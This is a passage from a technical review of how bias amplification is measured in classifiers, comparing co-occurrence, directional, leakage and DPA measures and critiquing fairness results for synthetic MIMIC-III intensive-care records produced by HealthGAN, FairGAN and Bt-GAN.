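The hospital's classifier does not predict a patient's group, so only the first figure applies. Its positive rate is 0.10 above the real one in group A and 0.10 below it in group B. Both changes strengthen the link between group and outcome, so they average 0.10. This is half the rise in the parity gap and equals the rise in leakage from 55% to 65%. With two groups and one yes-or-no outcome, these equalities hold whenever the predictions keep the direction of the original gap.

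Wang and Russakovsky tested the two figures by covering the people in COCO images, first with a noisy mask and then completely, and training five models for each version. Covering people hides cues to their gender, so gender should influence the predicted objects less. The attribute-to-outcome figure fell from 0.0009 to −0.0042 and then −0.0051. The outcome-to-attribute figure rose from 0.027 to 0.043 and 0.049, because the model had to infer gender from the surroundings. The 2017 measure also rose, from 0.010 to 0.019, which could mislead someone into thinking that covering people made the object predictions more biased. The difference between the two kinds of mask was small compared with the variation between runs.

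That variation is a general problem. In a test on photographs of faces, Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each. The designs ranked consistently by accuracy, but their confidence intervals for bias amplification overlapped, so they could not tell which design amplified bias more. They also reviewed 48 fairness papers from three leading conferences and found that 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

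The choice of reference can change the sign of the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns and occupations in sentences, then compared the same outputs with three references. The model's outcome-to-attribute amplification was 0.137 relative to "he" and "she" being equally common in every occupation, 0.037 relative to how often the words occur together in Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics.

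### Why balanced labels give zero

The 2017 measure includes a pair of object and gender only if that gender accounts for more than half of the object's images. If every object appears in as many images of men as of women, no pair qualifies, so the result is zero whatever the model predicts.

The directional measure fails for a related reason. It needs a link between group and label in the training data to tell strengthening from weakening. When labels are balanced across groups, its formula applies the same sign to both groups' changes, so opposite changes cancel. If 25% of patients in each group were readmitted and a classifier flagged 40% of group A and 10% of group B, the changes would be +0.15 and −0.15. The measure would give zero, although the parity gap had risen from zero to 0.30 and leakage from 50% to 65%. If the classifier also flagged too many or too few patients overall, the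 result would be nonzero but would reflect only that overall error.

One way round this is to count combinations of labels, as Dora Zhao and colleagues did in *Men Also Do Laundry* (Jieyu Zhao led the 2017 paper). On COCO, imSitu and a collection of celebrity faces, they found at least as much amplification for combinations of two or more labels as when they included single labels. Among single labels, amplification was larger for those that occur with men, while among combinations it was larger for those that occur with women. Their measure averages absolute changes, which stops increases and decreases from cancelling but makes a reduction in bias look like an increase. It can also be unstable. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reports that the measure's variance exceeded 850 when the training data were most skewed. The paper proposes a measure that uses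 only counts from the test set and gives rare groups more weight, though less than in proportion to their rarity.

### The leakage test on COCO and imSitu

Wang and colleagues took a different approach. Their attacker sees all the labels of an image at once, so it can find a link even if each label is balanced. Their procedure is easiest to follow for the COCO classifier that predicts only objects, not gender:

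1. They train an attacker, a neural network with four layers, to guess gender from the true object labels. They use equal numbers of men and women, so guessing at random gives 50%. On images that the attacker has not seen, it is right 67.72% of the time. This is the data leakage.
2. They train the classifier and measure its accuracy with F1, which is 53.75%.
3. They flip true labels at random until the labels also have an F1 of 53.75%. Gender is harder to guess from these, and leakage falls to 60.53%.
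4. They train another attacker on the classifier's outputs. It is right 70.46% of the time. This is the model leakage.
5. They subtract the matched data leakage from the model leakage. The leakage amplification is 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points.

They then repeated the procedure on smaller training sets, made by removing images until each label occurred about equally often with men and women.

| | COCO, full | COCO, balanced | imSitu, full | imSitu, balanced |
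|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Classifier's F1 | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |
| Data leakage | 67.72 | 53.15 | 68.26 | 53.99 |
| Data leakage after matching | 60.53 | 52.85 | 56.46 | 53.20 |
| Model leakage | 70.46 | 63.22 | 76.93 | 74.83 |
| Model leakage minus unmatched data leakage | 2.74 | 10.07 | 8.67 | 20.84 |
| Leakage amplification | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

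Balancing brought the data leakage close to 50%, but amplification hardly changed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. For example, even if cooking is balanced between men and women, children may often appear in the cooking images and appear more often with women. The classifier may then learn to associate children with cooking, and would predict cooking too often for women. COCO's annotators marked only 80 kinds of object, so most of what an image contains cannot be balanced.

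An experiment with covered images supports this. Wang and colleagues blacked out the whole rectangle around each person and trained the classifier on the rest of the image. Amplification on COCO fell from 9.93 to 5.29, so about half of it remained with the person hidden. Blacking out only the faces reduced it to 9.29. However, blacking out the rectangles also lowered F1 to 41.81, and weaknesses in the test could produce some apparent amplification in any case.

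### How much of the result comes from matching

Without accuracy matching, amplification on the full COCO set is 2.74 points. Matching adds 7.19 points, nearly three quarters of the total. On the balanced set, matching adds only 0.30 points, because the labels contain so little information about gender that random errors can remove almost none.

Whether balancing appears to increase amplification therefore depends on matching. Amplification stayed the same with matching but nearly quadrupled on COCO without it. Model leakage fell by 7.24 points on COCO and 2.10 on imSitu, so balancing did make gender somewhat harder to guess from the predictions, but it also made the classifier less accurate. The fall in leakage matters more than the amplification to a user who cares how much the final predictions reveal.

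Matching also assumes that random flips resemble ordinary mistakes. If an image contains 3 of 79 objects and every label is equally likely to flip, about 6% of the labels must flip to bring F1 down to 53.75%. This adds between four and five absent objects to each image and removes hardly any real ones. A classifier with the same F1 might instead miss half the objects in an image and add few. The leakage from labels with those errors might not be 60.53%, and each point of difference would change the amplification by a point.

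### Scores, labels and the choice of attacker

The two attackers also received different inputs, yes-or-no labels for data leakage and the classifier's continuous scores, before any threshold, for model leakage. Scores can reveal more than decisions, as they did on the census data, so some of the 9.93 points on COCO may come from this difference. A classifier that identified the objects in every image correctly, but with slightly higher scores for images of women, would appear to amplify bias.

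*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving the attacker the predicted labels. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "a stove" or "a kitchen", and then predicts the activity from those scores. The study used 20,792 images from imSitu, matched the labels to each model's F1, and averaged results over five runs.

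| Model | Accuracy | Leakage amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with no training on imSitu | 30.74% | 7.12 |
| Neural network trained on CLIP's features | 44.10% | 8.68 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 41.51% | 8.19 |
| Concept bottleneck model with the best bias reduction | 42.69% | 6.29 |

CLIP is a general model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. All four figures are less than half of the 20.47 points that Wang and colleagues found on imSitu. The classifiers and the selection of images also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall is due to using labels instead of scores. Still, amplification remains when both attackers receive the same kind of input.

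CLIP's 7.12 points are "amplification" only in a loose sense, because the model had never trained on imSitu and so can't have strengthened a link it learned there. The figure compares CLIP's predictions with imSitu's labels with random errors added, and any bias came from CLIP's own training data. The same ambiguity would arise if an analyst compared a hospital's own records with those produced by a generator that had learned from large amounts of outside data.

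Tong and colleagues point out that data leakage in imSitu is very similar to a simple average, because each image has only one activity and the best attacker guesses the gender that is more common for that activity. In their data, the more common gender accounts for 61.54% of the images on average, a figure one can calculate without training an attacker. This shortcut doesn't work for COCO, where the attacker has to deal with combinations of objects.

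Wang and colleagues tested how much leakage depended on the attacker by changing its size and training data. Model leakage on COCO ranged from 68.54%, with a quarter of the data, to 71.03%, with two layers and all the data. They consider this result robust. The 2.5-point range is small compared with the amplification of 9.93 points, but almost as large as the unmatched difference of 2.74. They varied only the attacker trained on the classifier's outputs, although amplification depends equally on the attacker trained on the labels.

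Each measured leakage is a lower bound on its true value, but amplification is the difference between two leakages, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference. If the attacker on the flipped labels falls 4 points short of the best possible and the attacker on the predictions falls 1 point short, measured amplification is 3 points too high. In caption data, where the attacker reads sentences, the choice of software that turns the sentences into numbers also matters, according to *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025).

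Tokas and colleagues measured leakage amplification on what is apparently the same balanced COCO set, with 3,078 images of men and 3,078 of women. For one classifier they obtained between 0.0006 and 0.0028, compared with Wang and colleagues' 10.37 points. If the new figures are differences in accuracy, they amount to less than a third of a point. However, Tokas and colleagues state that they scored attackers throughout by the inverse of cross-entropy, a measure of error that takes account of how confident each guess is. If this includes leakage amplification, the two sets of figures are on different scales and can't be compared. Tokas and colleagues also used different classifiers and only 12 objects. A figure for leakage amplification therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacker, its input and its scoring rule.

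### A directional version of leakage

Leakage amplification also says nothing about direction. For a classifier that predicts only outcomes this is a small loss, since it can't make biased predictions of gender. For a model that predicts both, Tokas and colleagues propose directional predictability amplification (DPA). It trains two attackers for each direction and scores them with a quality function Q, which is higher for better guesses. From attribute to outcome:

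- data bias: D = Q when an attacker guesses the true outcome from the true group
- model bias: M = Q when an attacker guesses the predicted outcome from the true group
- DPA = (M − D)/(M + D)

In the other direction, the attackers use the true outcome to predict the true group and the model's predicted group. Like Wang and colleagues, Tokas and colleagues first flip some of the true labels to match the model's accuracy.

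DPA was tested with a more elaborate version of the masking experiment. Models predicted gender from COCO images with part of each person covered, then the person's whole outline, then the whole rectangle around them. To confirm that bias was rising, the share of each gender prediction that depended on pixels outside the person was also estimated. The table gives the results for one network on images with unbalanced labels, in the direction from objects to gender.

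| | Uncovered | Partly covered | Outline covered | Rectangle covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the surroundings | 0.383 | 0.433 | 0.446 | 0.525 |
| DPA | −0.015 | 0.137 | 0.602 | 0.809 |
| Directional measure (2021) | −0.023 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.060 |
| Measure for label combinations | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.361 | 0.561 |
| Leakage amplification | 0.037 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.027 |
| Co-occurrence measure (2017) | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | −0.0016 | 0.015 |

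Only DPA and the directional measure rose at every step. With balanced labels, the directional and 2017 measures stayed at zero, as their formulas require, while DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104. The measure for combinations rose too, but Tokas and colleagues distrust it because it can't be negative.

The experiment is a fair test of the measures that separate the two directions, but less so of leakage amplification, which measures whether the predicted objects reveal a person's true gender. Covering people should reduce this leakage, as it did when Wang and colleagues blacked them out, so there was no reason to expect leakage amplification to rise. Matching may also have helped DPA. Covering a person presumably makes gender predictions less accurate, so matching flips more of the true gender labels. This lowers D, which raises DPA even if M stays the same.

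A second experiment ranked nine networks trained on imSitu by how strongly the concept of gender influenced their predictions of activities, which is the direction that leakage amplification does address. With unbalanced labels, DPA gave the same ranking except that two neighbouring networks were swapped, and with balanced labels it gave exactly the same ranking. Leakage amplification ranked the networks quite differently in both cases, but with balanced labels its values were so close to zero that their order means little.

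### Testing DPA on the 2,000 patients

Tokas and colleagues list accuracy among the suitable quality functions, but on the hospital's patients it misses the amplification even before any labels are flipped. In the real labels, 30% of group A and 20% of group B came back. The attacker's best guess is "no" for both groups, which is right for 70% of A and 80% of B, or 75% overall. The synthetic-trained classifier flags 40% of A and 10% of B. The best guess is still "no" for both groups, which is right for 60% of A and 90% of B, again 75% overall. M therefore equals D and DPA is zero, although the parity gap has risen from 0.10 to 0.30.

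Matching makes DPA positive for the wrong reason. After 10% of the real labels are flipped, the positive rates are 34% and 26%, guessing "no" is right for only 70% of patients, and DPA becomes (0.75 − 0.70)/(0.75 + 0.70) = 0.034. But a classifier that flagged exactly 25% of each group, with the same number of errors, would also score 0.034, so DPA cannot distinguish a classifier that removes the parity gap from the one that tripled it.

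The inverse of cross-entropy, which Tokas and colleagues used in their experiments, works better. With it, the attacker can gain by giving the two groups different probabilities, and the synthetic-trained classifier scores 0.054 without matching and 0.098 with it. However, the classifier with no parity gap still scores 0.038 after matching, which indicates amplification. Random flips move an outcome with a rate of 25% closer to 50%, which makes the outcome harder to predict even if it is unrelated to the group.

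DPA therefore mixes how much the group reveals about the outcome with how common the outcome is. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, using an example in which 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs and a quarter of each are hired. DPA treats these data as biased because the four combinations of gender and result are not equally common. Tokas and colleagues recommend the 2021 directional measure for such cases. Readmission, death and most other outcomes in health records are similarly unbalanced.

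The relative scale has a separate problem with chance level. In the example Tokas and colleagues use to argue for the scale, a rise from 0 to 0.05 scores 1. They report a score of about 0.06 for a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, but their formula gives 0.027.

The contrast is this large only if zero means no bias, as the paper requires. The paper says accuracy meets this requirement, but an attacker guessing between two equal groups is right half the time, so no bias means an accuracy of 0.50. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 then scores 0.05/1.05 = 0.048, and a rise from 0.95 to 1.00 scores 0.026. The first score should be far larger than the second, but it is less than twice as large. The score also can't reach 1, since even a rise from chance to perfect accuracy scores only 0.33.

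Subtracting chance first would fix this. The hospital's leakages of 55% and 65% become 0.05 and 0.15, and the relative rise is 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 instead of 0.083. However, the relative change is unstable near zero, where sampling error alone can make it large. A parity gap that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 would have a relative change of 0.33, the same as one that goes from 0.10 to 0.20, but with a few hundred patients per group the smaller change would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

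Tokas and colleagues also claim that dividing by the sum makes DPA less sensitive to the attacker. They varied the attacker's size on artificial data and on imSitu, and the relative version gave steadier results than the plain difference between M and D. But both versions used scores with no upper limit, the inverse of cross-entropy on imSitu and the inverse of another error measure on the artificial data, and the plain difference between two such scores can swing widely. The original leakage test uses accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, so the experiment does not show that this test is equally unsteady.

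### When classifiers amplify bias

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used small pictures of clothes, animals and objects to investigate when a classifier amplifies bias. They split the kinds of picture at random into a positive and a negative class, and created two groups by inverting some of the pictures. They could set the link between group and class to any strength by inverting more pictures from one class than the other. They measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's attribute-to-outcome measure.

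Amplification generally grew with the bias in the training data until that bias was nearly complete. They found no amplification when the data had no bias, but their measure is always zero for balanced labels. The result was probably still right, because they chose the pictures to invert at random, which left no unlabelled feature, like the children in the cooking images, that could carry the link.

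Small and very large networks amplified bias more than those in between. The amount of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network simple, had a similar effect, and the amount that minimised amplification did not give the highest accuracy. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, which Hall and colleagues attribute to the networks not having learned the bias.

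The clearest pattern was that amplification depended on whether the group or the class was easier to recognise. An inverted picture is easy to spot, and early in training the networks relied heavily on inversion, so amplification was high. It declined as they learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the networks had to predict inversion and the groups depended on the object, the networks reduced the bias early in training. In a last experiment, the researchers blended two pictures, one that determined the group and one that determined the class, and varied how visible each was. Amplification became positive only once the group's picture was more visible than the class's.

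If this also holds for tables of records, a generator might increase bias without changing any rate in the labels. Suppose synthetic patients have the right readmission rate in each group, but the generator has blurred the test results that predict readmission and kept the features that identify the group. Group membership is then easier to recognise relative to the outcome, and a classifier trained on these patients may rely on it more. Comparing the synthetic labels with the real ones would show no difference. Comparing the parity gap or leakage of the classifier's predictions for real patients with those of a classifier trained on real data might reveal one.

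## Intensive-care records: four measures on the same synthetic data

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues applied the leakage test, previously used on photographs, to synthetic hospital records, and also reported parity gaps and AUROC gaps. They compared their own generator, Bt-GAN, with two older ones, HealthGAN and FairGAN. FairGAN's parity gap in predictions of death in intensive care is almost zero, but an attacker can guess patients' ethnicity from those predictions nearly as well as with HealthGAN, which was not designed for fairness.

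### The records and the four predictions

The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 53,423 intensive-care stays by 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012. Researchers get access after taking a course on protecting research participants and signing a data use agreement.

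Ramachandranpillai and colleagues kept 33,798 patients with 42,276 stays and set aside 5,070 of the patients for testing. White patients make up 71% of the whole group and black patients 8%, so the test set should contain about 400 black patients. For each generator, they trained a linear model and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to predict four yes-or-no outcomes:

- death in the intensive care unit (ICU);
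- death in hospital;
- a stay of more than three days;
- a stay of more than seven days.

The fairness results come from the linear model, whose overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it predicts deaths. According to Johnson and colleagues, 8.5% of intensive-care stays in the full database end in death, so a rule that never predicts death would be right about 91.5% of the time. The linear model's accuracy for ICU death was 92.1% when trained on real data, 91.3% with HealthGAN's data, 89.5% with FairGAN's and 91.5% with Bt-GAN's. The F1 scores, which depend on finding the deaths, were 37.6, 34.2, 32.4 and 34.7, in the same order.

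### What each generator tries to remove

All three data generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs). Each trains one neural network, the generator, to turn random noise into records that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real. The discriminator is trained to tell those records from real ones.

HealthGAN does not try to remove bias. Yale, Dash and colleagues (2020) evaluated its resemblance, privacy, utility and footprint in *Generation and evaluation of privacy preserving synthetic health data*. Bhanot and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that such a method treats all columns alike because it has no information about which are sensitive. Any change it makes to the link between ethnicity and death is therefore accidental.

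*FairGAN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) adds a second discriminator. The generator takes a group and produces the features and outcome of a person in that group. The first discriminator compares the result with real records. The second is trained to predict the group from the features and outcome alone, and the generator is trained to fool both. If it fooled the second completely, the synthetic records of the two groups would have identical distributions. No generator can do this and also match the real data exactly when the real groups differ, so a weight, λ, sets the balance between the two goals.

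Xu and colleagues tested FairGAN on US census records with income as the outcome and sex as the sensitive attribute. The parity gap in the labels was 0.199 in the real data and 0.041 in FairGAN's. A linear attacker that predicted sex from the other columns had a balanced error rate of 0.154 on the real data and 0.386 on the synthetic data, where 0.5 is chance. FairGAN removed most of the gap in the labels, but the attacker could still predict sex from the features with a balanced accuracy of 61%.

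Bt-GAN replaces the second discriminator with a penalty on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two variables are independent. For a yes-or-no prediction and a sensitive attribute with two groups, zero mutual information is the same as a zero parity gap. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues apply the penalty to the whole generated record, features and outcome together, so the loss that training minimises is

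generation loss + α × estimated mutual information between record and sensitive attribute

They chose α = 0.5. At 1 the accuracy of the mortality predictions fell severely, and at 0 the penalty is switched off.

The two methods have nearly the same target but estimate it differently. When the groups are equally large, the quantity that FairGAN's generator minimises through the second discriminator (the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups) equals the mutual information between record and group. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues argue that their estimator has an advantage because it does not compete with the generator, so they can train it to convergence in every round. The advantage seems smaller than they suggest, because the estimator is itself a neural network trained to maximise its estimate, which the generator is then trained to reduce. The estimate is also a lower bound, so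 a weak estimator, like a weak attacker, makes the generator appear to leak less group information than it does.

Bt-GAN also tries to keep subgroups at their real size. During training, it tracks each subgroup's log disparity, the logarithm of the ratio of its odds in the synthetic data to its odds in the real data. It uses these scores to sample training records so that the generator learns more from underproduced subgroups. Finally, the original discriminator rejects some of the output to correct the distortion from this sampling. The published sampling formula must be incomplete, because it divides each record's score by the sum of all scores. Scores are negative for underproduced subgroups and positive for overproduced ones, so some records would get a negative probability.

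A version called Bt-GAN⁻ has the penalty but not the sampling. Like HealthGAN, it produced too few patients who died, too few aged 45 or under, and too many aged over 80.

### Gaps between white and black patients

The table gives the gaps in the linear model's predictions. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues describe positive values as a bias towards white patients and negative values as a bias towards black patients, which fits a gap calculated as white minus black. The real-data column is the reference.

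| | Real data | HealthGAN | FairGAN | Bt-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parity gap** | | | | |
| Death in ICU | −0.031 | −0.331 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Death in hospital | −0.046 | −0.154 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| Stay over 3 days | 0.022 | 0.224 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| Stay over 7 days | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| **AUROC gap** | | | | |
| Death in ICU | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Death in hospital | 0.043 | 0.082 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
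| Stay over 3 days | −0.003 | −0.104 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Stay over 7 days | −0.005 | −0.076 | −0.061 | −0.013 |

HealthGAN amplified both gaps for ICU death, the parity gap elevenfold and the AUROC gap fivefold. If 8.5% of patients die, an accuracy of 91.3% and an F1 of 34.2 imply that the classifier predicts death for about 4.7% of all patients. If it also predicts death at the same rate for the remaining ethnic groups as for white patients, a parity gap of −0.331 means that it predicts death for about 35% of black patients and 2% of everyone else. Black patients would then account for about 60% of the predicted deaths, though they make up 8% of the patients. Overall accuracy would barely reflect this disparity, since it is only 0.8 points lower than with real data.

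Part of the explanation may be that the classifier uses ethnicity as an input. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues analysed which inputs drive its predictions of death in hospital. Ethnicity had a large effect for white patients with real data, HealthGAN and FairGAN, and a smaller, more even effect with Bt-GAN. In a linear model, ethnicity adds the same amount to the score of every patient in a group. As in the worked example, this shift can widen the parity gap but cannot affect the AUROC gap. HealthGAN must therefore also have distorted other columns, or their links with death, to bring the AUROC gap to 0.15.

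The parity gap and the AUROC gap give different results for stays over seven days. HealthGAN left the parity gap at −0.004, while the AUROC gap went from −0.005 to −0.076. FairGAN's AUROC gap is almost as large, at −0.061. The parity gap alone would suggest that both generators handled long stays well. The difference is probably due partly to the classifier hardly ever recognising a long stay. With HealthGAN's data, its F1 was 8.5 and its accuracy 87.9%, so it correctly flagged a long stay for only about 0.6% of all patients. Such a classifier can rank one group's patients much worse without moving many of them across the threshold. This explanation is not conclusive, because the classifier also predicts few deaths, yet the parity gap for deaths grew a great deal.

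The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. About 400 black test patients with a death rate of 8.5% would include some 35 deaths, close to the 30 in the earlier example, where chance alone moved the AUROC gap by up to 0.11. The AUROC gaps for ICU death (0.03 for real data, 0.023 for FairGAN and 0.012 for Bt-GAN) are therefore too close to rank the three. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues attach a margin to each gap, often only ±0.001, which is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. It may describe the variation between repeated training runs.

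Three of Bt-GAN's four parity gaps are 0.000, with margins of 0.001 or less, which is implausibly small for a sample of this size. If a classifier flags 5% of patients in both groups, the rate measured among 400 black patients will typically be off by about a percentage point. For an outcome as common as a stay over three days, the typical error is more than two points. Gaps this small would be very unlikely on the real test patients and much easier to get on a large set of synthetic records. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues train classifiers on synthetic data and "validate the performance", but do not state which records they used to calculate the gaps. They also write of "predictions on HealthGAN-generated data". If they did calculate the gaps on synthetic records, the table does not show how the classifiers would treat real patients.

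### Low parity gap, high leakage

The leakage results cover ICU death only. The attacker guesses ethnicity, once from the labels in the generated data (data leakage) and once from the linear model's predictions (model leakage). The last column shows the highest score any attacker could reach from a single yes-or-no prediction, given the parity gap in the previous table and equal numbers of white and black patients. It uses the formula from the worked example, (1 + |parity gap|)/2.

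| | Data leakage | Model leakage | Difference | Ceiling from the parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | not reported | 60 | | 51.6 |
| HealthGAN | 63.17 | 65.42 | 2.25 | 66.6 |
| FairGAN | 60.81 | 62.97 | 2.16 | 50.3 |
| Bt-GAN⁻ | 50.45 | 49.16 | −1.29 | not reported |
| Bt-GAN | 49.90 | 48.31 | −1.59 | 50.0 |

HealthGAN's model leakage is just below the maximum its parity gap allows, as one would expect from a good attacker. FairGAN's leakage is 12.7 percentage points above its maximum, which is impossible if the leakage and the parity gap describe the same yes-or-no predictions for the same balanced groups. Leakage of 62.97% would require a parity gap of at least 0.26, but the reported gap is 0.005. The real data have the same problem. Their leakage is 60%, but their gap of 0.031 allows only 51.6%.

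The parity gap and model leakage give opposite results on whether FairGAN reduced or amplified bias. Compared with the classifier trained on real data, FairGAN reduced the parity gap from 0.031 to 0.005 but raised model leakage from 60% to nearly 63%.

At least one of the assumptions behind the ceiling must therefore be false. The attacker may have seen scores instead of decisions, and scores can reveal the group even when the parity gap is small. In the analysis of inputs, ethnicity remained important to the classifier trained on FairGAN's data, which supports this explanation. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues write only that the attacker trains on the model's "predictions", which could mean scores or decisions.

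If this is the cause, the two results are compatible. FairGAN's classifier would treat the groups almost equally, but perhaps only at the chosen threshold.

Scores cannot explain the data leakage, however, because the ICU death label is binary. FairGAN's data leakage of 60.81% would require a parity gap of at least 0.216 in its synthetic labels, meaning that one group's synthetic patients would die at a rate at least 21.6 percentage points higher than the other's. That would be strange, because FairGAN's second discriminator is meant to remove this difference, and the generator left a gap of only 0.041 in the census labels.

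Unequal group sizes could also raise leakage above the ceiling. In the MIMIC-III cohort, guessing "white" for every black or white patient would be right about 90% of the time. No generator scores near 90%, so the attackers' data probably did not have the cohort's actual proportions. A milder imbalance that differed between generators could still account for part of FairGAN's score. For example, if 61% of patients in a sample were white, an attacker that learned nothing from the records would score 61% by always guessing "white". Ramachandranpillai and colleagues do not mention balancing the groups, but Bt-GAN's scores near 50% suggest that they did so for at least that generator.

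The gaps and the leakage may also come from different records. The data leakage is certainly measured on synthetic patients, since it uses the labels in the generated data, but the parity gap may be measured on real test patients or a different synthetic sample. A classifier can have a small gap on one set of records and a large one on another, in which case a ceiling calculated from one set does not apply to the other.

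Of these causes, perhaps only an imbalance in the attacker's sample could explain all of FairGAN's row by itself. Four percentages per generator would answer most of the question without an attacker: the share of deaths among white patients and among black patients, in both the synthetic labels and the predictions.

### The missing correction and a stray F1

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues subtract data leakage from model leakage and call the difference bias amplification, citing the test that Wang and colleagues designed. But they leave out accuracy matching, which first adds random errors to the labels. They also start from the synthetic labels, so the difference measures what the classifier adds to the generator's output. Comparing the model leakage of the classifier trained on HealthGAN's data (65.42%) with that of the classifier trained on real data (60%) better shows HealthGAN's own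 contribution.

The omission can change the result substantially. Suppose the attacker saw one label and balanced groups, so that HealthGAN's data leakage of 63.17% corresponds to a label gap of 0.263. The classifier misclassifies 8.7% of patients. Flipping that share of labels at random reduces the gap to 0.218 and the leakage to 60.9%, which raises amplification from 2.25 to 4.5 points. For FairGAN, with an error rate of 10.5%, the same calculation raises amplification from 2.16 to 4.4 points.

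Wang and colleagues instead matched F1, which gives a very different correction when the outcome is rare. If 8.5% of the synthetic patients die, most random flips relabel survivors as deaths, so F1 drops quickly. About a quarter of all labels have to flip before F1 falls to the classifier's 34.2. Data leakage then falls to 56.7%, and amplification is 8.7 points. HealthGAN's classifier therefore amplifies bias by 2.25, 4.5 or 8.7 points, depending on the correction.

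Doing this properly also requires the right F1. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues write that the real-trained linear model had a leakage of 0.60 "with an F1 score of 92.3". Their results table gives that model an F1 of 37.6 on ICU death, and no F1 near 92.3 for any task. The quoted figure is close to the model's accuracy of 92.1%. Micro-averaged F1 over both classes equals accuracy, so 92.3 and 37.6 may come from different definitions of F1. Matching to 92.3 instead of 37.6 would flip hardly any labels.

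Bt-GAN's negative differences are reasonably read as zero amplification, not as evidence that the classifier removed bias. The attacker predicts ethnicity at about chance (50%) from both the labels and the predictions, so no information about ethnicity remains to be removed. Scores of 49.16% and 48.31% are noise around that level. Scores can even fall below 50% repeatedly, because when an analyst splits one balanced sample into a training part and a test part, a group with too many deaths in the training part has too few in the test part. An attacker that learned this accidental pattern will then do worse than chance. Bt-GAN⁻ scores about the same, although it misrepresents several subgroups, because the leakage test does not detect missing patients.

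### The proxy test

A generator may remove the link between ethnicity and death but leave another column that stands in for ethnicity. To test this, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues added an artificial column to the real data. It was 1 for 95% of black patients and 0 for the other 5%, with the values reversed for white patients. In the real data, ethnicity and the new column were both correlated with death. After training on these data, Bt-GAN produced records in which the column was as strongly correlated with ethnicity as before, but both were much less correlated with death.

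This result is useful for predicting death, because a classifier trained on these records gains little from using the proxy, even though the proxy identifies a patient's group almost perfectly. The proxy also keeps the synthetic patients realistic, since real records have many columns that differ between ethnic groups.

But this does not fit Bt-GAN's penalty on mutual information between ethnicity and the entire generated record, which includes the proxy. If the penalty had reached its target of zero, the proxy would have carried no information about ethnicity. Guessing ethnicity from the proxy would still be right about 95% of the time. The penalty must have weakened the link between ethnicity and the outcome, but either did not detect or did not remove the obvious link between ethnicity and the proxy. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues do not discuss this. If a user trained a classifier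 on the same records for another outcome, where the penalty had worked less well, the proxy could still bias its predictions by ethnicity.

The test is also limited. It was judged by correlations, and neither a parity gap nor leakage was reported. One column that matches ethnicity 95% of the time is also easier for an estimator to detect than many columns that each reveal a little about it.

### Other tests of health-record generators

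Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with all four measures. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* that such comparisons are hard because published generators come with separate code, conflicting software requirements and inconsistent evaluation. They rebuilt four older generators and a small language model in a common framework and report bootstrapped confidence intervals for every metric. Their tests cover privacy and utility but not bias between groups.

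Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022) had already examined HealthGAN on an extract from MIMIC-III in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, with a quite different result. They split the real data ten times, each time training HealthGAN on 70% of the patients and generating 100,000 synthetic records. They then trained random forests on either the real or the synthetic records to predict death within 30 days for the remaining real patients. The forests trained on real data correctly predicted a larger share of deaths among white patients than among black patients. With synthetic training data, this equal-opportunity gap shrank in almost every run and reversed in some.

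The two studies could both be right in principle. If a classifier predicts death far more often for black patients, it will identify more of the black patients who die, so the equal-opportunity gap shrinks or reverses while the parity gap grows. But the 2022 study also found an improvement in a measure that averages the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. A jump of 33 percentage points in predicted deaths would have produced many false alarms, so a jump that large cannot have been typical of the 2022 runs. The studies also used different classifiers, and the 2022 study chose each threshold to maximise balanced accuracy, which has a large effect when the outcome is rare.

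In the same study, HealthGAN also widened a gap between women and men. On cardiovascular disease records, classifiers trained on real data treated the two groups almost equally, but those trained on synthetic data did not. HealthGAN therefore does not consistently amplify or reduce bias. In MIMIC-III, it underrepresented black patients, who made up 9.9% of the real records and 6.5% of the synthetic ones.

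In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained HealthGAN and two other GANs on MIMIC-III. They measured only how the share of each combination of survival, ethnicity, age and sex in the synthetic data differed from its share in the real data. HealthGAN made 26 combinations much too common and 24 much too rare. The team then added synthetic patients that had passed two filters to every combination of sex, ethnicity and age with fewer than 150 real patients, and retrained the generator. The counts fell to 15 and 13. They did not test whether classifiers trained on the improved data had smaller gaps between groups.

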